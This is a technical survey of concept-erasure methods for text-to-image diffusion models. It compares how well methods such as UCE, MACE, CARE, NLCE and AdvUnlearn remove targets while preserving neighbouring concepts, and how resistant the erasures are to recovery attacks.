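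AdaVD is also less effective when other words in the prompt imply the target. It failed to remove Van Gogh's style from a prompt that also mentioned "The Starry Night". Doubling the strength of the subtraction helped, as did adding "Starry Night" to the erase list.

AdaVD is quick to set up but slows down the generation of every picture. On an A40 graphics processor, it needed four seconds to prepare ten targets and 1.8 seconds per picture, while a model edited with MACE needed 535 seconds of preparation and 0.9 seconds per picture. By these figures, MACE takes less total computing time after about 590 pictures, which a busy service could generate within minutes.

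### Choosing a better direction to remove

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) argues that AdaVD still damages other concepts because the direction it removes, $u$, includes features they share with the target. Its method, CARE, uses a small bank of kept concepts, called anchors, to find a direction $d$ that is more specific to the target.

A good direction has a large component of the target and small components of the anchors. If the anchors' value vectors are $b_1,\dots,b_M$, one can choose the $d$ that maximises

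$$\frac{(d^{\top}u)^2}{\frac1M\sum_m(d^{\top}b_m)^2+\gamma\|d\|^2}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives, up to a scale factor that doesn't affect the result,

$$d=\Big(\frac1M\sum_m b_mb_m^{\top}+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}u$$

CARE then makes AdaVD's subtraction along $d$ instead of $u$:

$$v_j'=v_j-\rho\,\frac{d^{\top}v_j}{d^{\top}d}\,d$$

The gate still depends on the similarity between $v_j$ and $u$. Calculating $d$ beforehand takes about a second and adds 0.7% to the time per picture.

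The shrinkage parameter $\gamma$ controls how much the anchors matter. When it is very large, the anchors have almost no effect and CARE reduces to AdaVD. When it is close to zero, $d$ becomes the part of $u$ perpendicular to every anchor, so any value vector that is a linear combination of anchors stays unchanged. This is SPEED's null-space idea applied to values instead of text embeddings.

The two-dimensional example shows what this protection costs. Let $(0.8,0.6)$ be the only anchor and keep $\rho$ at 1.

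| $\gamma$ | Target $(1,0)$ ends at | Anchor $(0.8,0.6)$ ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (AdaVD) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.6) |
| 0.5 | (0.24, 0.43) | (0.45, 0.80) |
| Close to 0 | (0.64, 0.48) | (0.8, 0.6) |

In the last row, the anchor doesn't change, but the target keeps 64% of its original component and becomes a shorter copy of the anchor. CARE therefore removes very little when the anchor closely resembles the target.

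Upman and colleagues tested joint erasure with $\gamma=0.5$. They copied the AdaVD results from the paper by Wang and colleagues. Lower is better in every column.

| Erased | Method | Snoopy (CLIP) | Mickey (CLIP) | SpongeBob (CLIP) | Pikachu (FID) | Dog (FID) | Legislator (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original model | 28.51 | 26.57 | 27.43 | – | – | – |
| Snoopy, Mickey | AdaVD | 20.29 | 19.93 | – | 5.84 | 2.41 | 6.43 |
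| Snoopy, Mickey | CARE | 19.45 | 22.55 | – | 4.98 | 2.18 | 5.34 |
| Snoopy, Mickey, SpongeBob | AdaVD | 19.39 | 19.73 | 20.34 | 6.86 | 2.79 | 7.26 |
| Snoopy, Mickey, SpongeBob | CARE | 19.45 | 22.56 | 18.40 | 6.86 | 2.27 | 5.55 |

With two targets, CARE changed every kept concept less than AdaVD did. SpongeBob's FID, for example, was 7.47 with CARE and 9.34 with AdaVD. With three targets, CARE preserved the dog and the legislator better than AdaVD did, and Pikachu equally well. But it erased Mickey less effectively, lowering his CLIP score by only about 60% as much as AdaVD did.

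Upman and colleagues see this as part of the trade-off between erasing and preserving, but an operator legally required to remove Mickey might disagree. The researchers didn't erase Mickey alone, so the joint erasure may not be the cause. His score hardly changed when SpongeBob was added as a target, which suggests that the number of targets matters less than something specific to Mickey, perhaps an anchor that resembles him.

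When CARE erased only Snoopy, SpongeBob's FID was 7.42, lower than with AdaVD, but the CLIP score for SpongeBob prompts fell from 27.30 to 22.74, about as low as Mickey's score when Mickey was a target. When CARE erased both Snoopy and Mickey, SpongeBob's CLIP score was 27.24. Pictures that barely differ from the originals shouldn't match their prompts so much worse, so someone should recheck these figures before relying on the gains in FID.

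$\gamma$ had an abrupt effect when Upman and colleagues erased Bruce Lee, although they describe it as a dial. His CLIP score was 30.01 at $\gamma = 0.10$, close to the unedited model's, but fell to 17.19 at 0.20 and barely changed from there up to 1.00. The FID for Tom Cruise, whom they meant to preserve, rose more steadily, from 4.42 at 0.10 to 10.06 at 1.00. The best setting is therefore close to the point where erasure fails, and an operator would need to check it for each kind of target.

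The choice of anchors mattered more than their number. Anchors closely related to Bruce Lee gave the worst results for both erasure (22.88) and preservation (9.98); the erasure result is what the example above would lead us to expect. Two anchors worked nearly as well as ten. UCE needs hundreds of protected concepts, but CARE needs only a few anchors because the gate already leaves most other concepts unchanged.

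### Finding the target's neighbours and its place in the picture

*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) tests dog breeds and flowers, which have much closer neighbours than cartoon characters do. Its method, NLCE, finds a target concept's neighbours automatically. It searches Wikipedia titles for names with similar text embeddings, drops abstract or obscure ones, and ranks the rest by how much their generated pictures resemble the target's.

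NLCE then works in three stages. It begins by changing the text embeddings as they enter the key and value matrices, using the operator

$$T=I-\beta\,\Pi_E+\kappa\,\Pi_N\Pi_E$$

Here $\Pi_E$ picks out the part of an embedding that lies along the target's main directions, and $\Pi_N$ does the same for the neighbours. Both give more weight to the stronger directions. With $\beta=\kappa=1$, the operator becomes $I-(I-\Pi_N)\Pi_E$, which removes only what the target doesn't share with its neighbours, as CARE also aims to do.

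The second stage looks for traces of the target in the picture. At each denoising step, NLCE does a trial pass and finds the tokens whose embeddings still have a large component along the target's directions. It adds their attention maps into one map of the patches they affect, then runs the step again with less attention from those tokens to those patches. The third stage sets the network's internal features to zero wherever the combined map exceeds a threshold.

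Shi and colleagues erased ten dog breeds together and, separately, ten flowers. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the requested breed or flower. GLoCE, an earlier method, also restricts its edit to part of the picture.

| Method | Erased dogs | Kept dogs | Erased flowers | Kept flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 3.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 23.3% |
| MACE | 0.4% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
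| AdaVD | 34.4% | 60.0% | 42.4% | 69.3% |
| GLoCE | 78.0% | 78.3% | 80.0% | 79.2% |
| NLCE | 26.8% | 91.9% | 24.4% | 91.8% |

NLCE preserved the other breeds and flowers far better than the other methods did, but about a quarter of the pictures still showed the target. The Chow accounts for part of this. The search returned names such as Chumlee and Wee Kim Wee as its neighbours, so the operator protected the wrong directions. Searching for "Chow (Dog Breed)" instead returned the Pomeranian and the Bernese mountain dog. Even if every Chow picture still showed a Chow, the other nine breeds would still appear in an average of about 19% of their pictures.

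NLCE's high figures for kept classes are probably due more to target detection than to its neighbour operator. When there are several targets, NLCE applies only the operators for those it detects in the prompt, by their wording or their embeddings, so most prompts for other breeds would run on an almost unchanged model. This would help explain why NLCE kept 91.9% of the other dogs when it erased ten breeds, but only 76% to 79% when it erased one. Also, changing $\kappa$, which controls how much of the neighbours to restore, from 0.8 to 1.2 had no effect on the 91.9% figure. UCE and MACE changed the model for every prompt, and they would presumably keep far more breeds if their edited weights were used only for prompts that named a target.

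The tests with a single target are more informative about the operator itself. When the Chesapeake Bay retriever was erased, NLCE kept 79.1% of the other breeds, compared with 74.5% for GLoCE, 60.7% for AdaVD and 49.1% for UCE. But NLCE still drew a recognisable retriever in 16% of pictures, while AdaVD drew none.

Another test puts two celebrities in one prompt and erases one of them. Detecting the target can't protect the second person here, because the method has to act on a picture containing both. NLCE left the target recognisable in at most 1.3% of pictures and kept the other person in 93% to 97%, while AdaVD kept the other person in 73% to 84%. GLoCE did as well as NLCE. SLD, which had failed on Snoopy, came close, with 92% to 95%.

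Styles were harder to remove, as they were with the weight edits. GPT-5, used as a judge, identified Van Gogh's style in 55% of pictures generated with NLCE and 76% with AdaVD, compared with 95% for the original model.

NLCE is slow for a method that requires no training. Preparing ten targets took 480 seconds on an A100, and generating each image took 5.0 seconds, compared with 3.0 for AdaVD and 2.3 for a model edited with UCE. Adding one target would take about 48 seconds.

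### GrOCE and its FID of zero

GrOCE, Han and colleagues' method, removes the target concept's words from the prompt. It builds a graph whose nodes are tokens from the text encoder's vocabulary and joins two tokens if their embeddings are similar enough. The similarity threshold is higher for tokens whose similarity to their neighbours varies more.

To erase "bear", GrOCE starts at that node and considers everything within two steps of it. It spreads a score outwards along the edges:

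$$s=e^{-3L}\,y$$

where $y$ is 1 for "bear" and 0 for every other token, and $L$ is the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the tokens connect. Tokens that many short paths link to "bear" score highest. The eight best form a cluster, which might include "grizzly" and "panda".

GrOCE then scores each token of the prompt by how strongly its embedding $f_i$ overlaps with the cluster's embeddings $x_j$, giving less weight to pairs that are further apart in the graph:

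$$\Big\|\sum_j e^{-0.8\,d_{ij}}\,(f_i^{\top}x_j)\,x_j\Big\|$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps between the two tokens. If the result is above 10, GrOCE deletes the token. The text encoder then encodes the remaining words as a new prompt, so the embeddings of later words no longer contain information from the deleted ones.

Han and colleagues report a CLIP score of 16.92 for Snoopy, the lowest in their comparison (AdaVD scored 20.14), and an FID of exactly 0 for Mickey, SpongeBob and Pikachu. When they erased a painter's style, the FID was also 0 for every kept artist.

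A score of 0 means the pictures before and after erasure were identical. This follows from the method as Han and colleagues define it. GrOCE passes any prompt that doesn't contain the target to the original model unchanged, and the same prompt with the same starting noise gives the same picture. A filter that returned a black image whenever the word "Snoopy" appeared in the prompt would also score 0 on Mickey.

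The zeros do show that GrOCE had no false positives on these prompts. The graph didn't place Mickey close enough to Snoopy for GrOCE to delete Mickey's name. This matters because the clustering step can fail badly. When Han and colleagues left it out, the FID for kept concepts was 426.74, presumably because GrOCE then deleted words from almost every prompt. A hosted service also benefits from leaving unrelated requests completely untouched, though any method that acts only on detected targets has this advantage.

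But the score can't measure what happens to neighbours inside the cluster, which Han and colleagues say GrOCE suppresses along with the target. That may be what an operator wants for "nudity", but someone who erases "bear" may still want pandas. A fair test would measure damage to the tokens closest to each target. It would also measure damage to the rest of the picture when a prompt names both a target and something else, as the two-celebrity test does. It should also include prompts that describe Snoopy without naming him, since GrOCE can delete only words that its graph links to the target.

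## Measuring the damage to neighbouring concepts

GrOCE's FID of zero for Mickey came from a test that left out the closest neighbours of the erased concept. Tests of methods that edit model weights often leave out these neighbours too, and rely on everyday captions from MS-COCO, which seldom mention them.

If one caption in a hundred mentions a neighbouring concept, and the edit lowers the CLIP score of those pictures by eight points, about as much as AdaVD lowered Snoopy's, the average over all captions falls by only 0.08. When Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh with five different methods, the CLIP scores on everyday captions ranged from 26.46 to 26.55, so a drop that small would go unnoticed.

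The method with the best FID on everyday captions can still do the most damage to neighbouring concepts. In the same test, Concept Ablation had the lowest everyday FID, 18.36, compared with 20.36 for SPEED. But its average FID for Picasso, Monet, Gauguin and Caravaggio was 70.8, the worst of the five methods, while SPEED's was 29.4, the best.

The contrast is larger for animals. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) used a method called Receler to erase "cat". CLIP still recognised every house and hot-air balloon the edited model drew, but it recognised only 12% of the lynxes, down from 94% before the erasure, and 27% of the tigers, down from 100%.

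### EraseBench and its four kinds of neighbour

That example comes from EraseBench, a benchmark of over 100 concepts that Amara and colleagues built to test neighbours. Each target has neighbours of one of four kinds:

- **Similar objects:** tigers and lynxes for "cat".
- **Similar artists:** Cézanne and Bernard for Van Gogh.
- **Subset and superset:** guppies and clownfish for "goldfish". Most of these neighbours are really siblings under one parent category.
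- **Habitual pairs:** the moon for "sun", or a key for "lock".

The candidate concepts came from a language model and existing lists such as ImageNet's categories, and people removed those that image models couldn't generate well even before erasure. Each concept has more than ten prompts, and each prompt is used to generate ten images from different starting noise.

Amara and colleagues erased one target at a time from Stable Diffusion with five methods. Two of them, Receler and AdvUnlearn, train the model to resist attempts to recover the erased concept. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which CLIP recognised the requested concept. A paraphrase is a synonym or subtype, such as "tabby" for a cat, or a description of an artist's style that omits the artist's name.

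| Method | Erased objects | Paraphrases | Similar objects | Erased artists | Paraphrases | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 80.7 | 69.0 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 52.2 | 61.0 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 36.7 | 49.2 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 61.9 | 40.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 37.4 | 27.4 |
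| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

UCE preserves neighbours best in both groups. It loses only two points on similar objects, but this is partly because it erases so little, leaving the target object recognisable in 41.8% of pictures.

The artist results are better evidence for UCE. It removed named styles about as well as MACE and kept similar artists recognisable 12 points more often. It was worse at suppressing styles that a prompt describes without naming, but that may not be a fault. A description of Van Gogh's style mentions Post-Impressionism and thick, swirling brushstrokes, some of which also fits Cézanne and Bernard. A method that suppresses the description will probably damage their styles too.

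The methods rank in the same order on concepts that are habitually paired, such as the sun and the moon. After erasing one concept in a pair, UCE kept the other recognisable in 86.1% of pictures, MACE in 70.7% and Receler in 57.5%, compared with 88.5% for the original model. After each method erased "sun", CLIP recognised the moon in 70% of UCE's pictures, 51% of MACE's and 36% of Receler's, compared with 73% before erasure.

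These averages can still hide severe damage to a single neighbouring concept. When UCE erased "goat", recognition of sheep fell from 99% to 37%, but it stayed at 95% with AdvUnlearn, which usually does more damage.

Some of the figures for targets are odd, though. Erasing "seal" with UCE raised the share of pictures in which CLIP recognised a seal from 53% to 74%. The original model scored only 37% on "goat" but 98% on "Nubian goat". CLIP was probably choosing between overlapping labels, so it may have labelled some ordinary goats as a particular breed. Comparisons between methods are therefore safer to rely on than the absolute figures.

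### Recognisable but damaged

Classifiers can miss distortion, since they can still recognise a tiger with five legs. To measure it, Amara and colleagues used RAHF, a model trained on people's ratings of generated pictures, which gives cleaner pictures a higher artifact score. After "cat" was erased, the score for related animals fell from 87.7 to 72.4 with UCE, 73.5 with MACE and 74.6 with AdvUnlearn, so UCE's advantage disappeared. For "goat", "lock" and "goldfish", UCE produced the cleanest pictures of the three methods but still scored six to ten points below the original model. Typical faults included misaligned body parts, cropped or shrunken subjects, nonsensical lettering and blur.

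Eleven people from the researchers' institution compared 50 pairs of pictures, each with one from the original model and one from UCE. They preferred the original's pictures for overall quality and found fewer distortions in them. The two models were closer on how well the pictures matched the text.

A third measure, Gecko, uses a language model to turn each prompt into questions and then answer them from the picture. After MACE erased "cat", for example, a prompt for a tiger on a rocky outcrop still produced parts of the scene but no tiger. Amara and colleagues ran Gecko on four targets. On prompts that didn't mention the target, the average score fell from 77.6 to 74.3 with UCE, 68.6 with AdvUnlearn and 67.9 with MACE. For similar objects, they also scored just the questions about whether the requested object was there. On these, AdvUnlearn did better than UCE, with 83.1% against 80.3%,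 while MACE scored 67.1% and the original model 89.0%.

As Amara and colleagues added more relatives of the cat, such as the tiger and the panther, to the protected set, pictures of those relatives improved but didn't fully recover, and cats began to reappear. Protecting a house, an elephant and a boat didn't prevent the distortions. The evidence is a set of example pictures, but it agrees with the earlier calculation, in which overlapping vectors forced a compromise.

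Surprisingly, erasing the target's synonyms along with it helped preserve similar objects. Their average artifact score was 71.9 when the edit erased only the target, 78.3 when it also erased synonyms, and 71.4 when it also erased unrelated concepts. A longer erase list therefore doesn't always do more damage to neighbouring concepts, at least when the additions are synonyms of the target.

### Side effects beyond the nearest neighbours

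In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) ran a second audit with more systematic prompts. They combined each of 79 everyday objects from MS-COCO with an optional size, colour and material, with three choices for each. That gives $4\times4\times4=64$ prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total. They generated four pictures per prompt and checked them with CLIP and three question-answering models, whose averages differed by less than three points. The table shows CLIP's results.

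| Method | Target and its variants recognised | All other concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% |

UCE again preserves the most, and here it removes nearly as much as MACE. Saha and colleagues tested four methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, and each method gave almost the same results on both versions.

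Concepts close to the target were damaged most. Erasing "cup" lowered recognition of wine glasses from 91% to 47% with UCE and to 43% with MACE. But the last column averages over every object except the target. Most of those objects are nothing like the target, so averages this low must include heavy damage to distant objects too. That conflicts with EraseBench, where houses and balloons were unharmed, and with the CIFAR-10 test, where UCE scored 98% on other objects.

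The adjectives may explain part of the difference. Some edits erased phrases such as "blue couch", and none of the methods could then draw a blue chair. But shared words can't explain everything, because the methods also struggled to draw a red clock after erasing "large bed". Until someone separates the results for plain prompts from those for prompts with adjectives, the loss of 33% to 47% of pictures is best read as a warning about detailed prompts.

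Adding an adjective to the prompt also helps an erased concept reappear. After "bird" was erased, the models still drew a bird when prompted for a "red bird", probably because the word "red" changes the embedding of "bird".

Erasure works less well on subclasses. When Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle", the edited models still drew vehicles in 92% to 95% of pictures when the prompts named cars, buses and other subclasses, compared with 96% for the original model. The lowest rates were 57% to 66%, for kitchen items and indoor objects. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the erasure. Someone who erases "vehicle" presumably wants no cars, but someone who erases a list of celebrities wants the model to keep drawing people. In EraseBench, erasing "bear" should also remove polar bears, which count as a paraphrase, but keep pandas, which count as a neighbour. The same picture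 can count as a success or a failure, so the editor has to decide before testing which related concepts should be erased and which should be kept.

One solution is to list all the variants. Saha and colleagues erased an object's variants, such as "red couch" and "large couch", and got better results by erasing them one after another than all at once. Each round probably reinforced the last, although earlier erasures can wear off when the targets are unrelated. They compared only how well the target was erased, so the damage to neighbouring concepts is unknown.

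### Attributes that move to another object

After "bench" is erased, a model given the prompt "a wooden bench and a bird" may draw a wooden bird. Saha and colleagues call this attribute leakage. CLIP detected the target's attribute (here, "wooden") on the other object in 35.0% of the original model's pictures. Among the edited models, the rate ranged from 52.1% with UCE to 61.1% with SPM.

They report that size leaks most, and it does have the highest rates. But the original model already had a rate of 55.3% for size, compared with 20.4% for colour and 30.2% for material, so the table gives the increase in percentage points, which is a fairer measure.

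| Method | Size | Colour | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | +11.2 | +29.7 | +9.6 |
| RECE | +20.7 | +25.1 | +20.0 |
| MACE | +16.0 | +29.3 | +25.7 |
| SPM | +17.9 | +29.5 | +30.1 |

By that measure, colour leaks most with UCE, RECE and MACE, and almost as much as material with SPM.

The attention maps suggest that, before the edit, "wooden" mainly affected the patches that showed the bench. The edit removes the bench but leaves "wooden" in the prompt, and the word then appears to affect the bird.

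Any removal might have this effect, since the adjective has lost the noun it described. One could test this by giving the original model the same prompt with the replacement concept in the target's place. If the original model also makes the bird wooden when the prompt has no bench, the method isn't the cause. A concrete replacement might prevent the problem, since "wooden" could then describe a table. Saha and colleagues didn't test either idea.

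Leakage is probably part of a wider loss of control over composition. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) tested models from which nudity had been erased. Methods that erased it strongly often left the model worse at matching attributes to objects, placing objects correctly and drawing the right number of them, while methods that preserved these abilities often failed to erase nudity reliably.

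### Why the ranking reverses for long lists

UCE leads both audits on preservation, but it did far worse than MACE in Li and colleagues' 100-celebrity test. The table shows this reversal in their own results, using FID on everyday captions. This measure is crude for the reasons above, but they calculated it the same way for short and long lists.

| Erased | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | 22.18 | 42.62 |
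| Snoopy, Mickey, SpongeBob | 28.71 | 66.39 |
| 10 celebrities | 83.81 | 37.25 |
| 50 celebrities | 209.93 | 45.31 |
| 100 celebrities | 185.46 | 50.41 |

UCE changes everyday pictures much less than MACE does when erasing up to three characters, but much more when erasing ten or more celebrities. This is probably because UCE's displacements add up as the list of erased concepts grows, while MACE gives its protected set more weight. The table can't show exactly how many erasures it takes for UCE to become the more damaging method, because the type of concept changes along with the number erased.

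The protected sets also differ. Amara and colleagues kept each method's default set, which for AdvUnlearn is everyday captions. Unlike the celebrity test, EraseBench therefore measures damage to neighbours that nobody specifically protected. Amara and colleagues also used the empty prompt wherever a method required a replacement for the target, and using a close relative instead would probably have done less damage.

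So the audits are the better guide for someone erasing one concept, and the celebrity test is better for someone erasing a hundred names with a list of people to keep. Neither covers erasing a hundred targets whose neighbours are unprotected, which may be the most common situation for a company. The mixed benchmark by Tu and colleagues comes closest, because it tests roughly ten other birds after nine are erased.

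### Over-erasure

Papers often put the lowest score for the target concept in bold, which encourages researchers to keep reducing it. Li and colleagues use the term "over-erasure" for reducing the score after the target has already disappeared, which usually damages other concepts.

When RECE erased Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob together, the CLIP score for SpongeBob fell to 16.23, compared with 21.39 for SPEED. Human judges found SpongeBob gone about equally often with both methods (99.07% for RECE and 98.80% for SPEED), but the FID for Hello Kitty, which was not erased, was 52.06 with RECE and 26.22 with SPEED.

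RECE and SPEED differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the lower score caused the damage. In the test with Snoopy alone, MACE erased him less thoroughly than RECE did (20.90 against 18.38) but changed Pikachu three times as much. Comparisons within a single method are more convincing. When Upman and colleagues raised CARE's $\gamma$ from 0.20 to 1.00, Bruce Lee's score hardly changed, but pictures of Tom Cruise became less and less like the originals.

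To estimate how far to erase a concept, an editor can swap it for its replacement in the prompts, generate images from the altered prompts with the original model, and score those images against the unaltered prompts. A perfect edit would give about the same score. If the edited model scores well below that, the edit is probably removing other content too, as when RECE turned Snoopy into an empty landscape.

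Stronger erasure is sometimes useful, though. Receler and AdvUnlearn heavily damaged the styles of similar artists, but they suppressed objects described in paraphrase better than UCE did. That trade-off may be acceptable for removing nudity, but it probably isn't for removing a cartoon dog.

### A test sheet

**Choosing the neighbours.** *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) automates the choice by taking, for each target, the 100 terms with the highest CLIP scores from WordNet, a database of English words, and generating ten pictures of each. This finds neighbours that people might overlook, but the closest terms can include synonyms of the target, which should be erased with it, so someone has to remove them from the list. WordNet also probably lacks most cartoon characters and actors, including Minnie Mouse, the paper's own example of a neighbour at risk. For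 such targets, it's better to rank names from a specialised list by prior shift. It's also better to leave out anything the original model can't draw. For example, Saha and colleagues list forks, beds and toasters as the easiest objects to erase, but the original model scored only 37% to 38% on them.

With a hundred targets, three unprotected neighbours per target and ten pictures per neighbour, each model generates 3,000 pictures. Ten pictures per neighbour can reveal only a very large drop in how often a recogniser finds the concept. If it finds the concept 80% of the time, the standard error is 13 points with ten pictures and 4 points with a hundred. A second round should therefore generate 100 new pictures of each of the 20 neighbours that did worst, with the same starting noise in both models. That noise should differ from the first round's, because some of the 20 will have done badly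 by chance. Even with 100 pictures, a drop of less than about 11 points may be due to chance. The two rounds require 10,000 pictures across both models, which takes two and a half hours at 0.9 seconds per picture.

A recogniser trained on the category is the best way to score the pictures. The general-purpose detector that Moon and colleagues built from a vision-language model was right about 83% of the time on characters and styles. If it errs equally often in both directions, a true drop of 15 points would appear as about 10. It is also useful to record what each picture shows, as well as whether it is correct. Shi and colleagues found that erasing a flower called Alpine sea holly produced pictures that resembled neighbouring flowers, which a yes-or-no score would count as a clean erasure. The *eval-unlearn* library, which includes twelve methods and nine measures, can automate much of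 this, but its public leaderboard covers only nudity.

**Signs of failure.** Report the worst neighbours separately from the average, and look at their pictures as well as their scores.

| Prompt | Example | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike | A lynx after erasing "cat" | The animal is missing, deformed, cropped or blurred |
| Shared name | Bill Murray after Bill Clinton | The face becomes generic or resembles the target |
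| Similar artist | Cézanne after Van Gogh | The style becomes plain or resembles another painter's |
| Habitual partner | The moon after "sun" | The partner disappears too |
| Broader term | "A person" after 100 celebrities | Ordinary people look worse or more alike |
| Borderline content | The Venus de Milo after nudity | The statue is missing or altered |
| Target with another object | "A wooden bench and a bird" after "bench" | The bird is wooden or missing |
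| Several objects | "Three apples to the left of a cup" | The number or arrangement is wrong |
| Target with an adjective | "A red bird" after "bird" | The target returns |

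## Testing whether erased concepts can be recovered

A prompt such as "red bird" can bring back an erased bird by accident, but some people will try to recover erased concepts on purpose. A model that passes every test with ordinary prompts therefore also needs to be tested with inputs chosen to bring the target back. Researchers have recovered supposedly erased concepts from many edited models, and *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) concludes from tests of many erasure methods that the methods did not truly erase the concepts.

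### Losing a concept and losing its name

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes avoidance from removal. Avoidance redirects the prompt away from the target, but the model could still draw the target from some other input. Removal makes the model unlikely to draw the target whatever the input. Testing with an ordinary prompt doesn't show which has happened, because either way the model draws a coherent picture of something else, as it also does for a string of random letters.

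UCE is a clear case of avoidance. Its edit has the same effect as multiplying every text embedding by one matrix. This matrix is normally invertible, so the edit loses no information, and some other embedding still produces the keys and values that the target's name used to produce. In the two-dimensional example with the first neighbour protected, the target $(1,0)$ now gives $(0,1)$, but the input $(0.25,0.75)$ gives $(1,0)$, the target's original embedding.

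*Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RECE, reports the same result in a real model. After a UCE edit, the word "nudity" produced landscapes and other unrelated pictures, but a different embedding still produced nudes.

### What the tester can control

Whether a tester can recover an erased concept depends on their access to the model. With prompt access, they can only enter text and see the resulting images, like a customer of a hosted service. With access to embeddings, they can supply the vectors that normally come from the text encoder, including vectors that match no word. With full weights, they can inspect and alter every part of the model, or generate images without any text.

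People who download a model get its full weights, so testing it only with prompts is not enough. They could also retrain the edited model, but none of the tests below includes retraining.

Prompt attacks also differ in how the tester finds the prompt. Gong and colleagues attacked a model from which RECE had erased nudity. An attack that needed no access to the model succeeded 13% of the time. Two attacks that used the model's weights to search for prompts succeeded about 65% of the time, and anyone can reuse a prompt once it has been found.

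### Repeating the edit on what it missed

RECE begins with a UCE edit. It then calculates which embedding now comes closest to producing the target's old output, erases that embedding with the same formula, and repeats. The whole edit took 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 for UCE.

Each extra erasure can damage other concepts. If $e$ is the newly found embedding, $v^*$ its desired output and $\lambda$ UCE's penalty on changing the matrix, then without a protected set a bystander $d$ shifts by

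$$\Delta W\,d=(v^*-We)\,\frac{e^{\top}d}{\lambda+e^{\top}e}$$

This shift goes to zero as $e$ gets shorter, so RECE adds a term that favours short embeddings. But the formula also erases short embeddings less completely. When erasing nudity, Gong and colleagues stopped after three rounds, because the embeddings found in later rounds no longer produced nudity and erasing them would only have harmed the model.

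In the tests in its own paper, RECE lowered the success rate of the attack without model access from 33% to 13%, and that of the two stronger attacks from about 80% to 65%. Erasing Van Gogh changed other painters' pictures only slightly, by an average LPIPS of 0.08, compared with 0.05 for UCE. But each round adds one embedding per target, and in the SPEED team's 100-celebrity test, RECE preserved the other celebrities about as badly as UCE did.

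### Training against adversarial inputs

Receler and AdvUnlearn alternate between searching for an input that brings the target back and training the model to resist that input.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, add a small "eraser" after each cross-attention layer, with 0.37% as many parameters as the U-Net. To keep it from changing the rest of the picture, they penalise its output $o^l$ in each of the $L$ layers wherever the attention map $M$ shows no sign of the target:

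$$\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\|o^l\odot(1-M)\big\|^2$$

They tested the parts separately by erasing the ten CIFAR-10 classes one at a time. The target column uses paraphrased prompts.

| Version | Target recognised | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| Eraser only | 34.9% | 77.4% |
| With localising penalty | 26.3% | 79.8% |
| With adversarial training | 20.9% | 76.2% |
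| With both | 17.6% | 82.1% |

Adversarial training alone lowered performance on the other objects by about one point, but adding the localising penalty more than reversed this loss. When Huang and colleagues ran a prompt attack themselves, the erased object returned in 13.7% of pictures, compared with 48.1% for ESD and 53.8% for UCE. Nudity returned in 31.2%, and violence, a much vaguer target, returned in 59.2% under another attack.

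To erase several targets, they average the outputs of separately trained erasers, and they show only example pictures of the results. With a hundred targets, each eraser would act at a hundredth of its strength. Averaging adapters had also already worked badly for MACE.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced AdvUnlearn in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. They started with ESD and erased nudity. Lower is better in both columns, and the unedited model's FID was 16.7.

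| Version | Attack success | Everyday FID |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 73.2% | 18.2 |
| With adversarial training | 43.5% | 26.5 |
| With a retain set as well | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| The same, training the text encoder instead of the U-Net | 21.1% | 19.3 |

The retain set is a list of 243 prompts for ordinary objects, from which a language model has removed anything related to the target. Training with it restored most of the picture quality but removed most of the robustness, until the researchers moved the training to the text encoder. Even then, pictures matched everyday captions somewhat less well than before erasure (a CLIP score of 29.0, compared with 31.1).

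Training takes 79 seconds for each of 1,000 steps, or about 22 hours per target on an A6000 graphics processor. A search that uses less compute cuts that to under three and a half hours, but the attack success rate rises to 28.9%.

AdvUnlearn is also much weaker against embedding attacks than against prompt attacks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that the embedding attack outperformed all three prompt attacks on each of the six targets they tested. It succeeded 28% of the time for Van Gogh, compared with 2% for the best prompt attack, and 44% of the time for garbage trucks, compared with 8%. Since AdvUnlearn and Receler both leave the U-Net's original weights unchanged, they are better suited to a hosted service than to a model whose components users can remove or replace.

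### Defining the target with pictures

Two methods from 2026 use pictures of the target as well as its name.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, call theirs TICoE. A language model writes a few dozen descriptions of the target, and each training step uses a random mixture of their embeddings $e_i$:

$$e=\sum_i w_ie_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1$$

The weights keep the mixture among the real descriptions, so training covers the region between them and avoids meaningless embeddings. Training also uses pictures of the target at several scales, which should help the model distinguish a gun from objects that look like one.

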